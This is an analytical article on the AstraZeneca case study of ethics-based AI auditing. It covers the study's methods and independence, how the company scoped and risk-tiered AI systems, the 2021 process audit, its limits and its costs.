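# The AstraZeneca Case Study of Ethics-Based AI Auditing

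## Ethics-based auditing and how the AstraZeneca study was made

In the last quarter of 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca had an outside firm check how well its staff were following the company's ethics principles for data and artificial intelligence (AI), which its board had published in November 2020. AstraZeneca has its headquarters in Cambridge, England, and employed more than 76,000 people at the time. A non-disclosure agreement keeps the firm's name secret, so researchers call it "the external auditor" and describe it as a leading professional services firm. Jakob Mökander, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, observed the preparations and the audit for about a year.

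Most of the public evidence about the audit comes from three texts. The first is the case study itself, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022). Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, was Mökander's doctoral supervisor. Later that year, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) turned the experience into advice for managers at other companies. Three of the five people who wrote this Frontiers paper (named after the journal *Frontiers in Computer Science*) worked for AstraZeneca. Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), reissued the case study as chapter 4 with a longer account of the methods.

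### What ethics-based auditing is

Ethics-based auditing is a structured process for checking an entity's past or present behaviour against ethical principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a department, an organisation or a piece of software. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021), an earlier article with the same main title as the thesis, Mökander, Morley and colleagues used "ethics-based" to name the standard that the audit applies. They preferred it to "ethical" because an "ethical audit" could mean an audit that the auditor conducts ethically.

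That standard goes beyond the law. Suppose a company promises to train its AI systems on inclusive datasets. Even if no law requires this, an auditor can ask the team where the data came from, which groups of people are missing from it, and who approved it. Publishing a code of conduct is not an audit because it involves no such questions. The auditor takes the principles as given, however, so a company with weak principles could do well in the audit by following them perfectly.

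A process audit covers an organisation's procedures, responsibilities and documents, and whether its units follow them. In a technical audit, the auditor examines an AI system itself, either by reading its code or by feeding it many inputs and studying the outputs. For example, if a company uses software to assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial, a process auditor can check whether the company requires such software to be tested for bias and whether the team kept a record of the test. Finding out whether the software treats some patients worse requires a technical audit.

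The AstraZeneca audit was a process audit and included no technical audit of any individual system. From the start, it therefore covered only part of what Mökander and colleagues had recommended a few months earlier. In the 2021 article, they had advised combining checks on the reasons behind a system's decisions, on its code, and on the effects of its outputs.

Audits can also be internal, where the organisation assesses itself, or external, where an outside expert organisation does so. Outsiders tend to see less of a company's inner workings, but they may spot serious flaws missed by insiders who expect to find things in order. At AstraZeneca, the company's internal audit function coordinated the work and the external auditor carried it out. The results were for the company's own decision-makers, so the audit was external only in who did the assessing.

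Why expect any of this to help? In the thesis Mökander gives three supporting ideas:

- Regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance. If a team documents each step, someone can later trace a bad decision to its cause and to the person responsible.
- Attention to risk during design can prevent harm before it occurs. It may also save money: the case study includes an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in the testing phase than in the design phase.
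- An auditor who is independent of the audited organisation, or at least of its ordinary chain of command, will judge more objectively and professionally.

The case study relies on only the first two of these. It leaves out independence, which is odd because Mökander and colleagues had already treated it as a precondition of auditing in 2021. They allowed a specially designated department to run the audit instead of an outside firm, provided that it did so separately from regular management.

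### What nobody had tested

By 2020, more than 75 organisations had produced guidelines for AI or automated decisions, and most shared the same five principles: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just, and be able to explain what the system does. Procedures for checking adherence to them were also becoming more common. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had drafted guidance on auditing AI, and the large accounting firms were developing services for clients.

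There was much less evidence of what happens when a company buys such a service and tries to carry out the audit. Researchers had audited a few particular systems. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, had shown in 2018 that commercial facial analysis tools were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and another team had audited AI in radiology. But as Mökander points out, academic researchers designed and ran those audits themselves. Their work could show that an audit finds faults in a system, but not how a company with tens of thousands of staff fits an audit into its existing controls, or who inside the company resists. To Mökander's knowledge, no academic researcher had previously published a study of a company going through this process.

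### How Mökander gathered the evidence

Mökander and Floridi asked how companies fit ethics-based auditing into their existing governance structures, what challenges they meet in practice, and how best to prepare for and conduct such an audit. All three questions are descriptive. The researchers did not try to measure whether the audit changed the behaviour of any AI system, so the study cannot show whether such audits make AI safer or fairer.

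Observation ran from November 2020 to December 2021. Mökander joined the weekly meetings of AstraZeneca's R&D Data Office, the team that looks after research data, and had online access to its working folders. Some meetings were internal, and employees used them to prepare for the audit or review its results. In others, the external auditor questioned employees and went through their documents. Everything took place online because the staff worked in different countries and Covid-19 restricted travel. Mökander signed a separate non-disclosure agreement with the external auditor to attend.

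Being there throughout let Mökander note the options that staff discussed and dropped, as well as the ones they settled on, without having to rely on what people remembered afterwards.

Besides the meetings, the study included interviews with 18 people, some of them more than once, including managers, software developers and at least one of the external auditors. Mökander found them by referral, while trying for a mix of roles, genders, ethnicities and educational backgrounds. Referrals are a sensible way to find the key people in a large organisation, but they tend to miss people who have never heard of the project, and a company-wide set of principles has to reach them too.

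Each interview lasted one to two hours. The thesis includes the 33 questions that guided the interviews, though conversations could depart from them. Some questions invite criticism, such as those about the constraints people had met. Others slightly encourage a positive answer. For example, a question about what value the ethics principles would bring to the interviewee and to AstraZeneca assumes that they would bring some.

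Mökander took notes rather than making recordings, to put people at ease. This may well have produced franker answers, but it also means that the quotations in the case study come from notes, and no one can check their wording or context against a recording.

Mökander then sorted the notes using NVivo, a program for analysing text. He gave each interesting or recurring topic a short label, or code, then grouped the codes into sub-themes and the sub-themes into themes. For instance, the codes "access" and "data storage" went into the sub-theme "data management", which went into the theme "verifying claims". He ended up with 76 codes, 26 sub-themes and nine themes. These counts reflect how finely he divided the material, not how many of the 18 people held a given view or how strongly. The nine themes, which became the findings of the case study, were verifying claims, balancing interests, deciding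 which systems the rules cover, harmonising standards, internal communication, external collaborations, catalysing change, measuring progress, and costs.

Mökander and Floridi write "we" throughout, but according to the thesis, Mökander collected and analysed the data and drafted the article. In a signed statement in an appendix, Floridi says he gave input on the ideas, commented on the arguments and edited the manuscript. The findings therefore depend heavily on what one observer noticed and wrote down.

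### Why AstraZeneca

Besides AstraZeneca, Mökander and Floridi considered a German car maker that was about to hold an ethics-based audit, and had extensive talks with it. They did not choose the company because its audit would be purely internal, with no independent third party, and because they had no stable institutional relationship with it that would secure their access.

AstraZeneca offered both, used AI for many different tasks, and had long experience of working under ethical standards. When Mökander began doctoral research in autumn 2020, the company had just decided to hold an audit the following year, which made it possible to follow the process from the publication of the ethics principles onwards.

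These are good reasons to choose a case to learn from, but they also mean that the study describes a company willing to let an outsider watch, in an industry used to scrutiny. A more reluctant company might have met different problems or hidden them better.

### How independent was the research?

AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and the funding was already in place when Mökander proposed the audit as a subject. Mökander writes in the thesis that the proposal was "well received". A committee at the Oxford Internet Institute gave ethical approval, but the study also needed the company's agreement. Mökander acknowledges that AstraZeneca stood to gain from the study. Senior staff wanted to know whether auditing could help them apply their new principles, and the company had a communications interest in being associated with research on responsible AI.

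The authors took several precautions. The university administered and paid the studentship, so no money passed directly from AstraZeneca to Mökander. Mökander told the people at the company that the research would be critical, and made clear to interviewees that he was an independent researcher. The authors also compared what employees told them with other sources. Mökander and Floridi disclosed the funding and discussed it as a limitation.

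Paying through the university makes it harder for a sponsor to use money to sway a particular finding, but it does little to reduce the influence of a working relationship. Mökander needed the team's goodwill for more than a year to keep attending the meetings. Disclosure helps readers, but it does not change what people chose to say in front of a researcher their employer was funding.

Managers and developers often asked Mökander for advice, such as which systems the audit should cover and which measures to use. Mökander "felt a desire to help" but worried about becoming a member of the audit team. As a compromise, Mökander gave no opinion on specific problems but pointed staff to sources about their options. Mökander also noted down questions that interested both sides and left them until the observation was over. One of these led to an article on how to classify AI systems, written with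 Margi Sheth of AstraZeneca and others.

This is a reasonable compromise, and Mökander deserves credit for describing it in the thesis. Still, choosing which sources to recommend is a form of advice. If staff designed part of the audit after reading the suggested sources, Mökander was partly observing the effects of those suggestions. The thesis contains no record of which suggestions staff took up, so there is no way to tell how much this matters.

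Taken at face value, two descriptions of the researchers' role at AstraZeneca conflict. In the case study, the authors present themselves as independent researchers, but in the Frontiers paper, Mökander and colleagues write that over 12 months "we helped guide and coordinate the roll-out of AI governance" at the company.

Two footnotes in the Frontiers paper credit Sheth, Mimmi Gersbro-Sundler and Peder Blomgren, all of the R&D Data Office, with shaping and driving the work, and say that Mökander and Floridi "observed and documented" it from the third quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2022. So "we" probably refers to a mixed team in which the employees guided and the academics observed. But Mökander had also been observing the R&D Data Office, and the thesis thanks the same three employees for providing access to the research material. They went from being observed to being his co-authors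 within about two years, and Sheth shares first authorship of the Frontiers paper with him. The paper properly declares the employment and the funding, but it is best read as an account by participants and cannot serve as independent confirmation of the case study.

The case study has a stronger claim to independence, and its contents give some reason to trust it. It reports that parts of AstraZeneca still did not know about the document setting out the new rules when the audit took place, and that one participant doubted the exercise had anything to do with AI. A company would hardly choose to advertise either detail, and a researcher trying to please a sponsor could easily have left them out. Flattering statements, such as the claim that the external review gave AstraZeneca "valuable feedback", need more care. That claim is especially hard to check because the external auditor's name is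 secret, so other researchers do not know whom to ask.

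## November 2020 to autumn 2021: from ethics principles to working rules

AstraZeneca develops, tests and sells medicines, and had an annual turnover of about $26 billion at the time of the study. Its researchers had always relied on statistics to find out whether a candidate drug worked, so the company already had procedures for managing data, quality and safety. Mökander and Floridi describe three of the ways in which staff were also using AI:

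- **Drug discovery.** A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a gene, a disease and a drug. Researchers used such graphs to combine existing knowledge about a disease, find new connections and design better clinical trials.
- **Medical images.** Image recognition software cut the time needed for analysis by more than 30% and improved accuracy, by AstraZeneca's own account.
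- **Reports of adverse events.** An adverse event is a medical problem that occurs while a patient is taking a drug. Language-processing software sorted reports of these events by type and severity, so that staff could respond to the serious ones sooner.

The risks vary widely. A poor suggestion from a knowledge graph may waste months of laboratory work, but if software gives a serious safety report low priority, patients may keep taking a dangerous drug.

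### From a one-word principle to a written commitment

The board's five ethics principles apply to both data and AI:

- **Private and secure:** respect privacy, use data only in ways that fit its intended purpose, and design secure systems.
- **Explainable and transparent:** be open about what systems can and cannot do, document the algorithms, and be able to explain decisions.
- **Fair:** use suitable data and treat people equitably.
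- **Accountable:** match the controls to the risk, and try to anticipate harm.
- **Human-centric and socially beneficial:** keep people in charge of the systems and responsible for the benefits.

Little in this list was unusual. In *Why healthcare providers need a policy on AI ethics*, the law firm Pinsent Masons called AstraZeneca a leader in its sector for setting out its own principles, but noted that they overlapped heavily with an ethics guide and checklist that the European Commission had endorsed.

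To make the principles easier to act on, AstraZeneca wrote a compliance document that broke each one into more specific commitments. "Fair" became two commitments. The company says it will "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", and it promises to treat people and communities fairly and equitably in the design and process of its AI systems and in how the outcomes are distributed.

This gives an auditor more to check than the single word "fair". But "endeavour" only commits staff to trying, and "inclusive" leaves open which groups a dataset must cover and in what numbers. The second commitment also covers outcomes, but it explains "fair" by using the word "fairly". A developer whose system makes errors for 5% of men and 8% of women could not tell from these commitments whether the gap was acceptable.

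The compliance document may also have added less to the public principles than its purpose suggests. On transparency, it commits the company to being open about the "use, strengths, and limitations" of its systems, and Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same words from the published principles. However, AstraZeneca may have written them for the compliance document first and published them later.

### Local rules with central support

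AstraZeneca's business areas ran their own operations, which made it hard to impose one detailed set of rules on all of them. The R&D function regularly built its own AI systems, for example, while sales staff in Commercial mostly used analytics software to support other work. Any new AI rules also had to fit with the company's existing rules on data, quality, product safety and sustainability.

AstraZeneca therefore let each business area develop its own structures for governing AI, as long as they were consistent with the ethics principles. An area could take account of its own goals, ways of working and experience with digital technology. But two areas could apply the same principle through quite different controls, which makes the areas harder to compare.

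Besides the compliance document, the company set up two kinds of central support. One was the Responsible AI Playbook, an online collection of guidance on developing, testing and using AI systems. The R&D Data Office created it, but anyone in the company could consult it. It directed staff to relevant resources and summarised the regulations for different uses of AI. Staff kept updating it, which helps when the technology changes quickly, but an auditor therefore needs to know which version a team was following.

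The other was a pair of new bodies. The AI resolution board reviewed high-risk uses of AI, while the Responsible AI Consultancy Service advised teams on ethics, helped them put the principles into practice and monitored how they governed their projects. Combining advice with monitoring is attractive because the advisers already know the projects, but a team may be slower to ask for help with a problem if the same people are checking up on it. Mökander and Floridi do not report how many cases the board reviewed or whether it ever stopped a project, so it is hard to judge how much power it had in practice.

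### Which systems do the rules apply to?

None of this could work until staff knew which systems and processes the rules covered, which lawyers call their material scope. Defining this scope was difficult, and in the Frontiers paper, Mökander and colleagues recall "countless meetings" on the subject.

Representatives of the internal audit function warned that if the company defined AI too narrowly, it could miss risks and do nothing about them. Some managers and statisticians in IT and R&D worried instead that a broad definition would add needless controls to methods the company had used for years. One manager told Mökander that the team had no AI projects and that its large-scale data analysis used only statistical methods that had long been "standard practice in the industry".

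The manager was right that if a team has used a method for decades under controls that work, another review will take time and may find nothing. But a method's age is a poor guide to how people use it. A simple formula from the 1950s can still exclude older patients from a trial, and so can a doctor using no software. Some ethical problems come from the decision itself, whatever technology people use to make it, which is one reason "is this AI?" was an awkward question.

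AstraZeneca's high-level definition of AI was loose enough for each business area to refine. For practical decisions, the company used the Playbook instead, which listed capabilities a system might have, such as emulating cognitive tasks, and gave examples of what was in or out of scope.

In one of these examples, a statistician runs a T-test as part of data analysis. This use is outside the scope of AstraZeneca's AI rules. A T-test is a standard way of comparing the averages of two groups. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and another 100 take a placebo, and blood pressure falls by an average of 8 points in the first group and 5 in the second. The test shows how likely a gap of at least 3 points would be if the drug made no difference.

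An automated statistical test is in scope, however, if it informs decisions that affect people. The Playbook's example is assigning patients to the arms of a clinical trial, which receive different treatments. Software could use the same T-test to check whether the arms differ in average age as patients join, then place the next patient to keep them balanced. It would be in scope because the test runs automatically and the result affects which treatment a patient receives. A team like the manager's, which used only traditional statistics, could therefore still have systems that fell under the rules.

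This seems a sensible place to draw the line, but some cases fall in between. An ordinary T-test may lead a company to abandon a drug, which affects everyone who might have taken it, but people make that decision and the company's existing controls on research apply. If software instead runs the test every night and sends a recommendation to a doctor, who almost always follows it, two reasonable managers could disagree about whether that is "automated", and a list of examples would not settle the matter. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that the list did not define AI and was not enough to produce a full inventory of the company's systems, a gap that later affected how the auditors chose projects.

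### Low, medium and high risk

Staff classified each system in scope as low, medium or high risk, based on the types of risk it posed to people and to the organisation, and on how far it made decisions without human judgement. Higher-risk systems had to meet stricter requirements.

The trial software would probably score high on the first criterion, because a bad assignment could harm a patient or spoil the trial. Its score on the second would depend on whether a doctor approved each assignment. Mökander and Floridi give no rule for combining the two scores, so it is unclear whether a doctor's approval would move the software from high to medium risk.

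Neither criterion directly covers how likely the harm is, although risk assessments usually combine likelihood with severity. Autonomy may be a rough substitute for likelihood, because someone who checks every decision can catch mistakes if they have the time and knowledge to disagree with the software.

Even so, the tiers had practical advantages. Mökander and colleagues note in the Frontiers paper that employees already understood risk assessments, so the company could add AI to its existing quality management. It also did not have to rely on a definition of AI that new technology might soon make obsolete.

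The Frontiers paper describes the choice of scope as a trade-off between precision, ease of use and generality. For example, a rule that covers "all neural networks" is precise and fairly easy to apply, but misses harmful systems that use other techniques. A rule that covers "anything that could affect a person" is general, but includes almost everything a drug company does. A long questionnaire about each system's data, design and purpose might be both precise and general, but few busy managers would want to fill it in. AstraZeneca chose a scope that was easy to apply and accepted some uncertainty about unfamiliar cases.

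### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

Two of the people involved, Mökander and Sheth, returned to the problem with Floridi and the statistician David Watson in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2023), which reviews earlier attempts to classify AI systems in order to govern them. They looked for classifications that pick out the systems needing extra oversight and no others, that non-experts can apply with little effort, and that will not soon go out of date. They found three basic models, which can be applied to AstraZeneca's example.

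A Switch classifies a system as AI only if it meets all of a few requirements. For example, a 2020 definition from the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, requires a system to make decisions by independent inference and adapt to its context. This excludes the T-test, but it arguably also excludes the trial software if its formula never changes, even though AstraZeneca specifically wanted to include that kind of system. The EU's 2021 draft of its AI Act risked including too much. It listed "statistical approaches" among the techniques that could make software AI, so even a program for running T-tests might have qualified if its results influenced decisions.

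With a Ladder, staff rank systems by their potential for harm. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed one with five levels in 2018, ranging from no special measures to a complete ban. The T-test would go at the bottom and the trial software higher up, perhaps at the level where a system needs approval before use. Nobody has to decide whether either is AI, but someone has to assess the risk of every system. Mökander and colleagues point out that managers may prefer to deal with risks themselves if reporting them could bring more oversight or end the project. At a company like AstraZeneca, the people who know a system best may therefore have a reason to give it a low rating.

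A Matrix classifies a system by several features at once. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published one in 2022 with four main dimensions: the context, the data, the model, and the task and output. For the trial software, these would be a clinical trial, patients' health records, a fixed formula and an assignment to a treatment. This detail helps people choose safeguards. For instance, someone filling in the data entry might check whether the records leave out certain groups. But the statistician would also have to classify a T-test on all four dimensions before finding that it needed no extra controls.

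Mökander and colleagues rate the Switch as the simplest model, the Ladder as the most stable and well suited to its purpose, and the Matrix as the most comprehensive but the most laborious. They do not recommend a single model for every organisation, and they expect many to combine them. AstraZeneca had in effect already combined two, with the Playbook's examples as a rough Switch and the risk tiers as a Ladder.

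The ratings are plausible, but they come from a review of documents and the researchers' own reasoning. Nobody asked employees to classify real systems using each model. A simple experiment would be to have several managers separately classify the same 20 systems, then measure how often they agreed on scope and risk level. Without a test like this, it is hard to know whether AstraZeneca's approach produced consistent decisions.

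### How the EU later drew the line

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines AI more narrowly than the 2021 draft did. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the definition. The key requirement is that a system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count.

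The Commission excludes systems intended solely for hypothesis testing, so AstraZeneca's T-test would be outside the definition, as it was outside the company's rules. The trial software is harder to classify because it helps to assign patients, which goes beyond testing hypotheses. It probably still falls outside the definition if it only follows a formula that people wrote, but it would probably be AI if it had learned from earlier patients' data how to group new ones.

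AstraZeneca's rules would cover both versions, because both affect patients. A company that applied its ethics principles only to software that meets the EU's definition of AI could overlook other software that affects people in the trial just as much.

The European Commission's guidelines give some support to the manager who saw no AI in standard statistics. The Commission excludes from the definition of AI certain systems that improve or speed up well-established methods such as linear regression. It also suggests that many years of established use may indicate that a system does only "basic data processing". AstraZeneca chose not to adopt a similar argument.

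The two sets of rules have different purposes, since a company can tolerate some ambiguity in a voluntary policy but a court has to decide whether a law applies. Yet the European Commission also relies heavily on examples and accepts that no exhaustive list is possible. Its guidelines are not binding, and when it first published them in February 2025, it said it would update them as new questions arose. Most systems that meet the legal definition of AI face no requirements under the Act. As at AstraZeneca, the obligations depend mainly on risk.

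### Getting the rules to the staff

AstraZeneca took more than six months to agree on the ethics principles and another year to embed them across the business. The sustainability team led the drafting. The drafters consulted executives about strategy, senior developers about the risks of AI, and heads of business areas about how the principles compared with existing codes of conduct. They also asked academics and industry experts for comments.

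Mökander and Floridi call this process "bottom-up" and report extensive consultation with employees, although most of the insiders they list were senior. The consultation was partly meant to win support, since managers and developers were unlikely to prioritize a policy they did not understand or agree with. The next stage was more clearly top-down, as the company sent value statements and compliance documents to staff who were already receiving many messages about other policies.

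About four full-time employees drove and coordinated the work during 2020 and 2021. If all four were there throughout, they put in roughly eight person-years, not counting the time of senior leaders and other participants. The team was small for the company's size, with one coordinator for every 19,000 employees, so managers in the business areas must have done much of the work of explaining the rules.

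Parts of the company were still unaware of the compliance document at the time of the audit, about a year after the board had published the principles. Mökander and Floridi do not say how large these parts were or whether they used any high-risk systems. Unawareness would matter far more in a team building software for clinical trials than in a small office with no AI.

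## The audit at the end of 2021: what was examined and what proved difficult

The audit against the ethics principles took 14 weeks, roughly the last quarter of 2021. AstraZeneca's internal audit function made the arrangements, including inviting Mökander to the meetings, while a team from the external auditor asked the questions and assessed the answers.

The team reviewed how the company as a whole governed AI, asking whether its procedures were sound and complete and whether the different parts of the organisation followed them. It also reviewed in depth selected projects that developed or used AI. With the trial software, for example, an auditor can learn from a company-wide review whether anyone has to approve such a system before a team uses it, and from an in-depth review whether the team got that approval and what evidence the approver saw.

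The auditors had the same objective in every business area, but Mökander and Floridi note that the audit methods varied because the areas worked so differently. R&D had a central office that managed its data, while data analysis in Commercial was scattered and often involved outside partners who knew the local market.

### Interviews and sample documents

The evidence came from interviews with key decision-makers and a sample of documents. To check the commitment to "robust, inclusive datasets", for example, the auditors asked how staff had collected, cleaned and processed the data. They did not examine the datasets in detail, or the source code or model outputs.

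This method can still reveal a lot, such as when a manager says a committee approved a system in March but there are no minutes of the meeting. But both the manager's account and the documents come from the people being audited. A team with a biased model and tidy records might do better in the audit than a team with a good model and poor records. Mökander and Floridi do not say how many documents the auditors read or who chose them.

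### Why the auditors avoided a checklist

The auditors wanted to know how far teams followed good practice in software development and whether they had suitable safeguards. They could have used a checklist of yes/no questions, such as "Has someone tested this system for bias?" Checklists make informal habits more consistent, and a developer worried about a model can point to the list when a manager wants to skip a test. But people can also tick the boxes without thinking about the questions.

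The auditors asked open-ended questions so that managers and developers could explain how and why they had built a system. Staff had to consider, for example, what evidence could show that a system was "fair" or "robust". One of the external auditors said the rich information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions".

A developer who has compared a model's errors for men and women can truthfully say that the team tested for bias. If the auditor asks how, the answer may reveal that nobody compared errors for older and younger patients.

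According to Mökander and Floridi, the most fruitful discussions were those in which AstraZeneca's experts and the auditors worked out how to measure the properties of particular models. This approach makes audits less consistent, because two auditors who ask different follow-up questions may reach different conclusions about the same project. It also makes it harder to repeat the audit a year later to see whether the team has improved. An auditor who helps a team choose its measures may also be slower to criticise those measures.

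### What metrics are good for

Companies that spend money on AI governance want to show that it works, preferably with numbers. Mökander and Floridi agree that audits should include metrics, but they warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. For instance, if AstraZeneca judged its business areas by the share of projects with a completed bias form, managers would make sure staff completed the forms, whether or not the models became fairer.

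Fairness is especially difficult to audit because there are many ways to measure it. Mökander and Floridi cite a list of more than 20. One of the best-known definitions, demographic parity, requires a system to accept the same proportion of each group. Another, individual fairness, requires it to treat similar people similarly.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women volunteer for a trial, and that software accepts everyone with a health score above 70. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women score above 70, the software treats people with the same score alike but accepts a larger share of the men. To accept half of each group, it would have to turn away ten men who scored above 70 and accept ten women who did not. Mökander and Floridi call these two definitions of fairness mutually exclusive. That is slightly overstated, because the software could satisfy both if equal numbers of men and women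 scored above 70, but when the numbers differ, someone has to choose between the definitions.

Numbers can still narrow the choice. Imagine three versions of a model that picks out serious adverse event reports:

| Version | Serious reports missed | Gap between older and younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3 percentage points |
| B | 5% | 1 percentage point |
| C | 6% | 2 percentage points |

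Version C is worse than B on both counts, so the team can drop it. A and B form a Pareto frontier, meaning that choosing the one that is better on one measure requires accepting a worse result on the other. The team still has to decide whether the smaller gap is worth the extra missed reports, which it can't determine from the table.

Mökander and Floridi conclude from the audit that metrics are mainly useful for starting discussion, informing design choices and revealing the values built into a system. They do not think metrics can certify a system as ethical. This is good advice for a design team but less helpful to a board that wants to know whether the company is doing better than last year. Mökander lists defining performance indicators for AI systems among AstraZeneca's difficulties.

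### Who chose the projects?

AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select relevant projects for in-depth review.

Relying on managers to put forward projects is a serious weakness, because they have good reason to choose ones with complete records. This need not be dishonest, since well-run projects may be the first that come to mind. A manager who believes the team has no AI, as one interviewee did, will put forward nothing.

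The auditors had no list of systems, so they could not review every high-risk one or draw some conclusions about the whole group from a random sample. They could learn how the chosen projects were doing but not how typical those projects were.

Mökander and Floridi argue that any ethics-based audit will struggle to produce verifiable claims, which an outsider can check against evidence, until the whole organisation agrees on which systems the rules cover. For example, nobody can check the claim that "all our high-risk systems have had a bias test" without knowing which systems are high-risk.

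### Patients or contracts?

The audit also showed that the business areas had different ideas of risk. Many people in R&D worked directly with patients and their data, and they typically thought of risks to patients. People in Commercial usually thought of financial or contractual risks.

For example, R&D and Commercial might both assess software that uses health records to predict demand for a drug. Someone in R&D might worry that the records could reveal patients' identities, while someone in Commercial might worry about breaking the contract with the records' supplier. Both concerns are reasonable, but they could easily lead the two employees to put the same software in different risk tiers.

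Professional background also affected how people understood "AI ethics". One interviewee said that colleagues with years of experience in data protection "immediately think of privacy breaches" when they hear the term. Mökander and Floridi use the remark to illustrate R&D's concern for patients, but it seems to show instead that specialists may reduce five principles to the one they already know.

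The auditors also could not assume that more controls would always be safer. AstraZeneca trains AI systems to detect how patients respond to treatment and to link physical reactions to the safety risks of particular drugs. If a new system like this waits months for approval, staff may take longer to notice that a drug is harming people.

### Data that only the suppliers could see

Asking how staff had prepared their data worked only for systems that AstraZeneca had trained itself. Like most large companies, it also bought some systems and developed others with partners. In 2019, for example, it began working with BenevolentAI, a British start-up, to look for treatments for chronic kidney disease. In 2021, it began working with GRAIL, an American company, on detecting cancer early.

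When a system came from an outside vendor, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see what data the vendor had used or how it had trained the system. In one audit meeting, a participant answered a question about training data with "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." The participant had tried and failed to get the data, and told the auditors to ask the external partner.

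AstraZeneca had therefore made a commitment about its datasets that it could not check for some systems. If auditors can look closely only at in-house systems, managers also have an incentive to outsource the risky ones. Floridi calls moving unethical work to a country or organisation with weaker rules "ethics dumping". There is no report of anyone at AstraZeneca doing this, but Mökander and Floridi consider the risk serious enough to recommend changes to procurement.

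A technical audit could have filled part of this gap. If the contract allowed it, an auditor could run a vendor's software on records from different patient groups and compare the errors without seeing the training data.

### "I don't see what this has to do with AI"

The participant who could not get the supplier's data, identified as P14, also objected that the audit discussion covered only basic assumptions and the completeness of documents, and said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". Mökander and Floridi report that some other interviewees were also surprised that nobody reviewed the code, data or outputs in detail.

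They defend process auditing on several grounds. Even if the inner workings of an AI system are hard to follow, people can explain what they designed it to do and why. A process audit also requires less access to trade secrets than a code audit, so it is easier to carry out. And an auditor who helps a company improve how it builds software can influence future systems as well as current ones, without having to look for someone to blame.

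These are fair points, but another of their arguments is weaker. They point out that outsiders can make verifiable claims about AI systems by analysing public information, without access to the data or the model. The work they cite is about auditing recommendation systems, whose recommendations outsiders can study. That work supports examining a system's outputs, which AstraZeneca's auditors did not do in any detail.

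A process audit can verify claims about quality management, such as whether a company tests its high-risk systems before use. But Mökander and Floridi also concede that, without a technical element, it is "fundamentally unable" to verify claims about the effects that self-learning systems may have over time. For example, a model that sorts adverse event reports might work well when a company introduces it, then get worse as it learns from new reports that staff have mislabelled.

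The limit applies more widely than they suggest. Suppose the trial software is meant to balance the ages of the patients in each arm with a fixed formula, but a programmer has entered the wrong column name, so it balances their ID numbers instead. The software never learns or changes, and the team may have followed every procedure and kept complete records. An auditor who reads the records and interviews the team will probably miss the mistake unless someone has already run a test that exposed it.

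P14 was right that documents alone could not show whether AstraZeneca's systems worked as intended. But a good procedure would require testing this, so P14 was wrong if the complaint meant that procedures have nothing to do with AI.

### What changed as the audit approached

Some of the clearest effects came before the audit was finished, or even started. Mökander and Floridi report that the prospect of an audit motivated managers to talk to their teams about the ethics principles. It also gave business areas a reason to develop controls, because they would soon have to show that they were following the principles.

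One employee said working with the AI Ethics and Governance team was beneficial because "it pushed me to think about my project in different ways", and came away with new points to consider when developing an AI system. This is encouraging, but the employee was praising AstraZeneca's own specialists, and a company could employ such a team without paying for an external audit.

The audit's effect is hard to isolate. AstraZeneca was promoting its new rules throughout 2021, so some of these conversations would probably have taken place anyway. The best evidence that the audit made a difference may be the complaints about it. Several interviewees were concerned about how much attention went into preparing for it, and one had to remind the team that the aim was "to do the right thing", not to pass an audit.

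If managers discuss the principles because auditors are coming, they may stop once the auditors have left. Mökander ended the observation in December 2021, too soon to see whether they did.

### What it cost

AstraZeneca's staff spent about 2,000 hours on the audit. The case study does not make clear whose hours these were, but in the Frontiers paper Mökander and colleagues specify that employees worked them and that the external auditor's fee was an additional cost.

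The 2,000 hours spent on the audit over 14 weeks are equivalent to three to four people working full-time. That is a little more than one person's working year, whereas coordinating the wider roll-out took roughly eight person-years. The work fell on the relatively few people who had to find documents and answer questions, though averaged over the whole workforce it comes to about a minute and a half per employee.

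Mökander and Floridi call the audit "relatively light-touch". Testing individual models and acting on the auditors' recommendations would both have added to the cost. Acting on the recommendations could mean, for example, adding a step to the development process or having someone check a system's decisions.

They cite an estimate that certifying one AI system under the EU's AI Act would cost €16,800–23,000 on average, or about 10–14% of its development cost. The estimate comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for the European Commission. AstraZeneca's audit looks expensive by comparison. If staff time cost €75 an hour, the 2,000 hours alone would come to €150,000.

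But the two figures cover different work. Certification under the Act involves a conformity assessment, which *How to prepare for the EU AI Act’s conformity assessments*, an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes as evaluating high-risk systems against the Act's requirements. AstraZeneca's auditors assessed a whole company's procedures, plus an unknown number of projects, against voluntary principles. Some of the questions overlap. For instance, the checks in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) include whether a risk management system is in place and whether the developer used high-quality data. But the EU estimate is a price per system, while a single review of company-wide procedures can be relevant to hundreds of systems.

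The estimate also leaves out a large cost that some companies would face. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping their products up to standard. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the think tank that led the study, puts the cost of setting one up from scratch at €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

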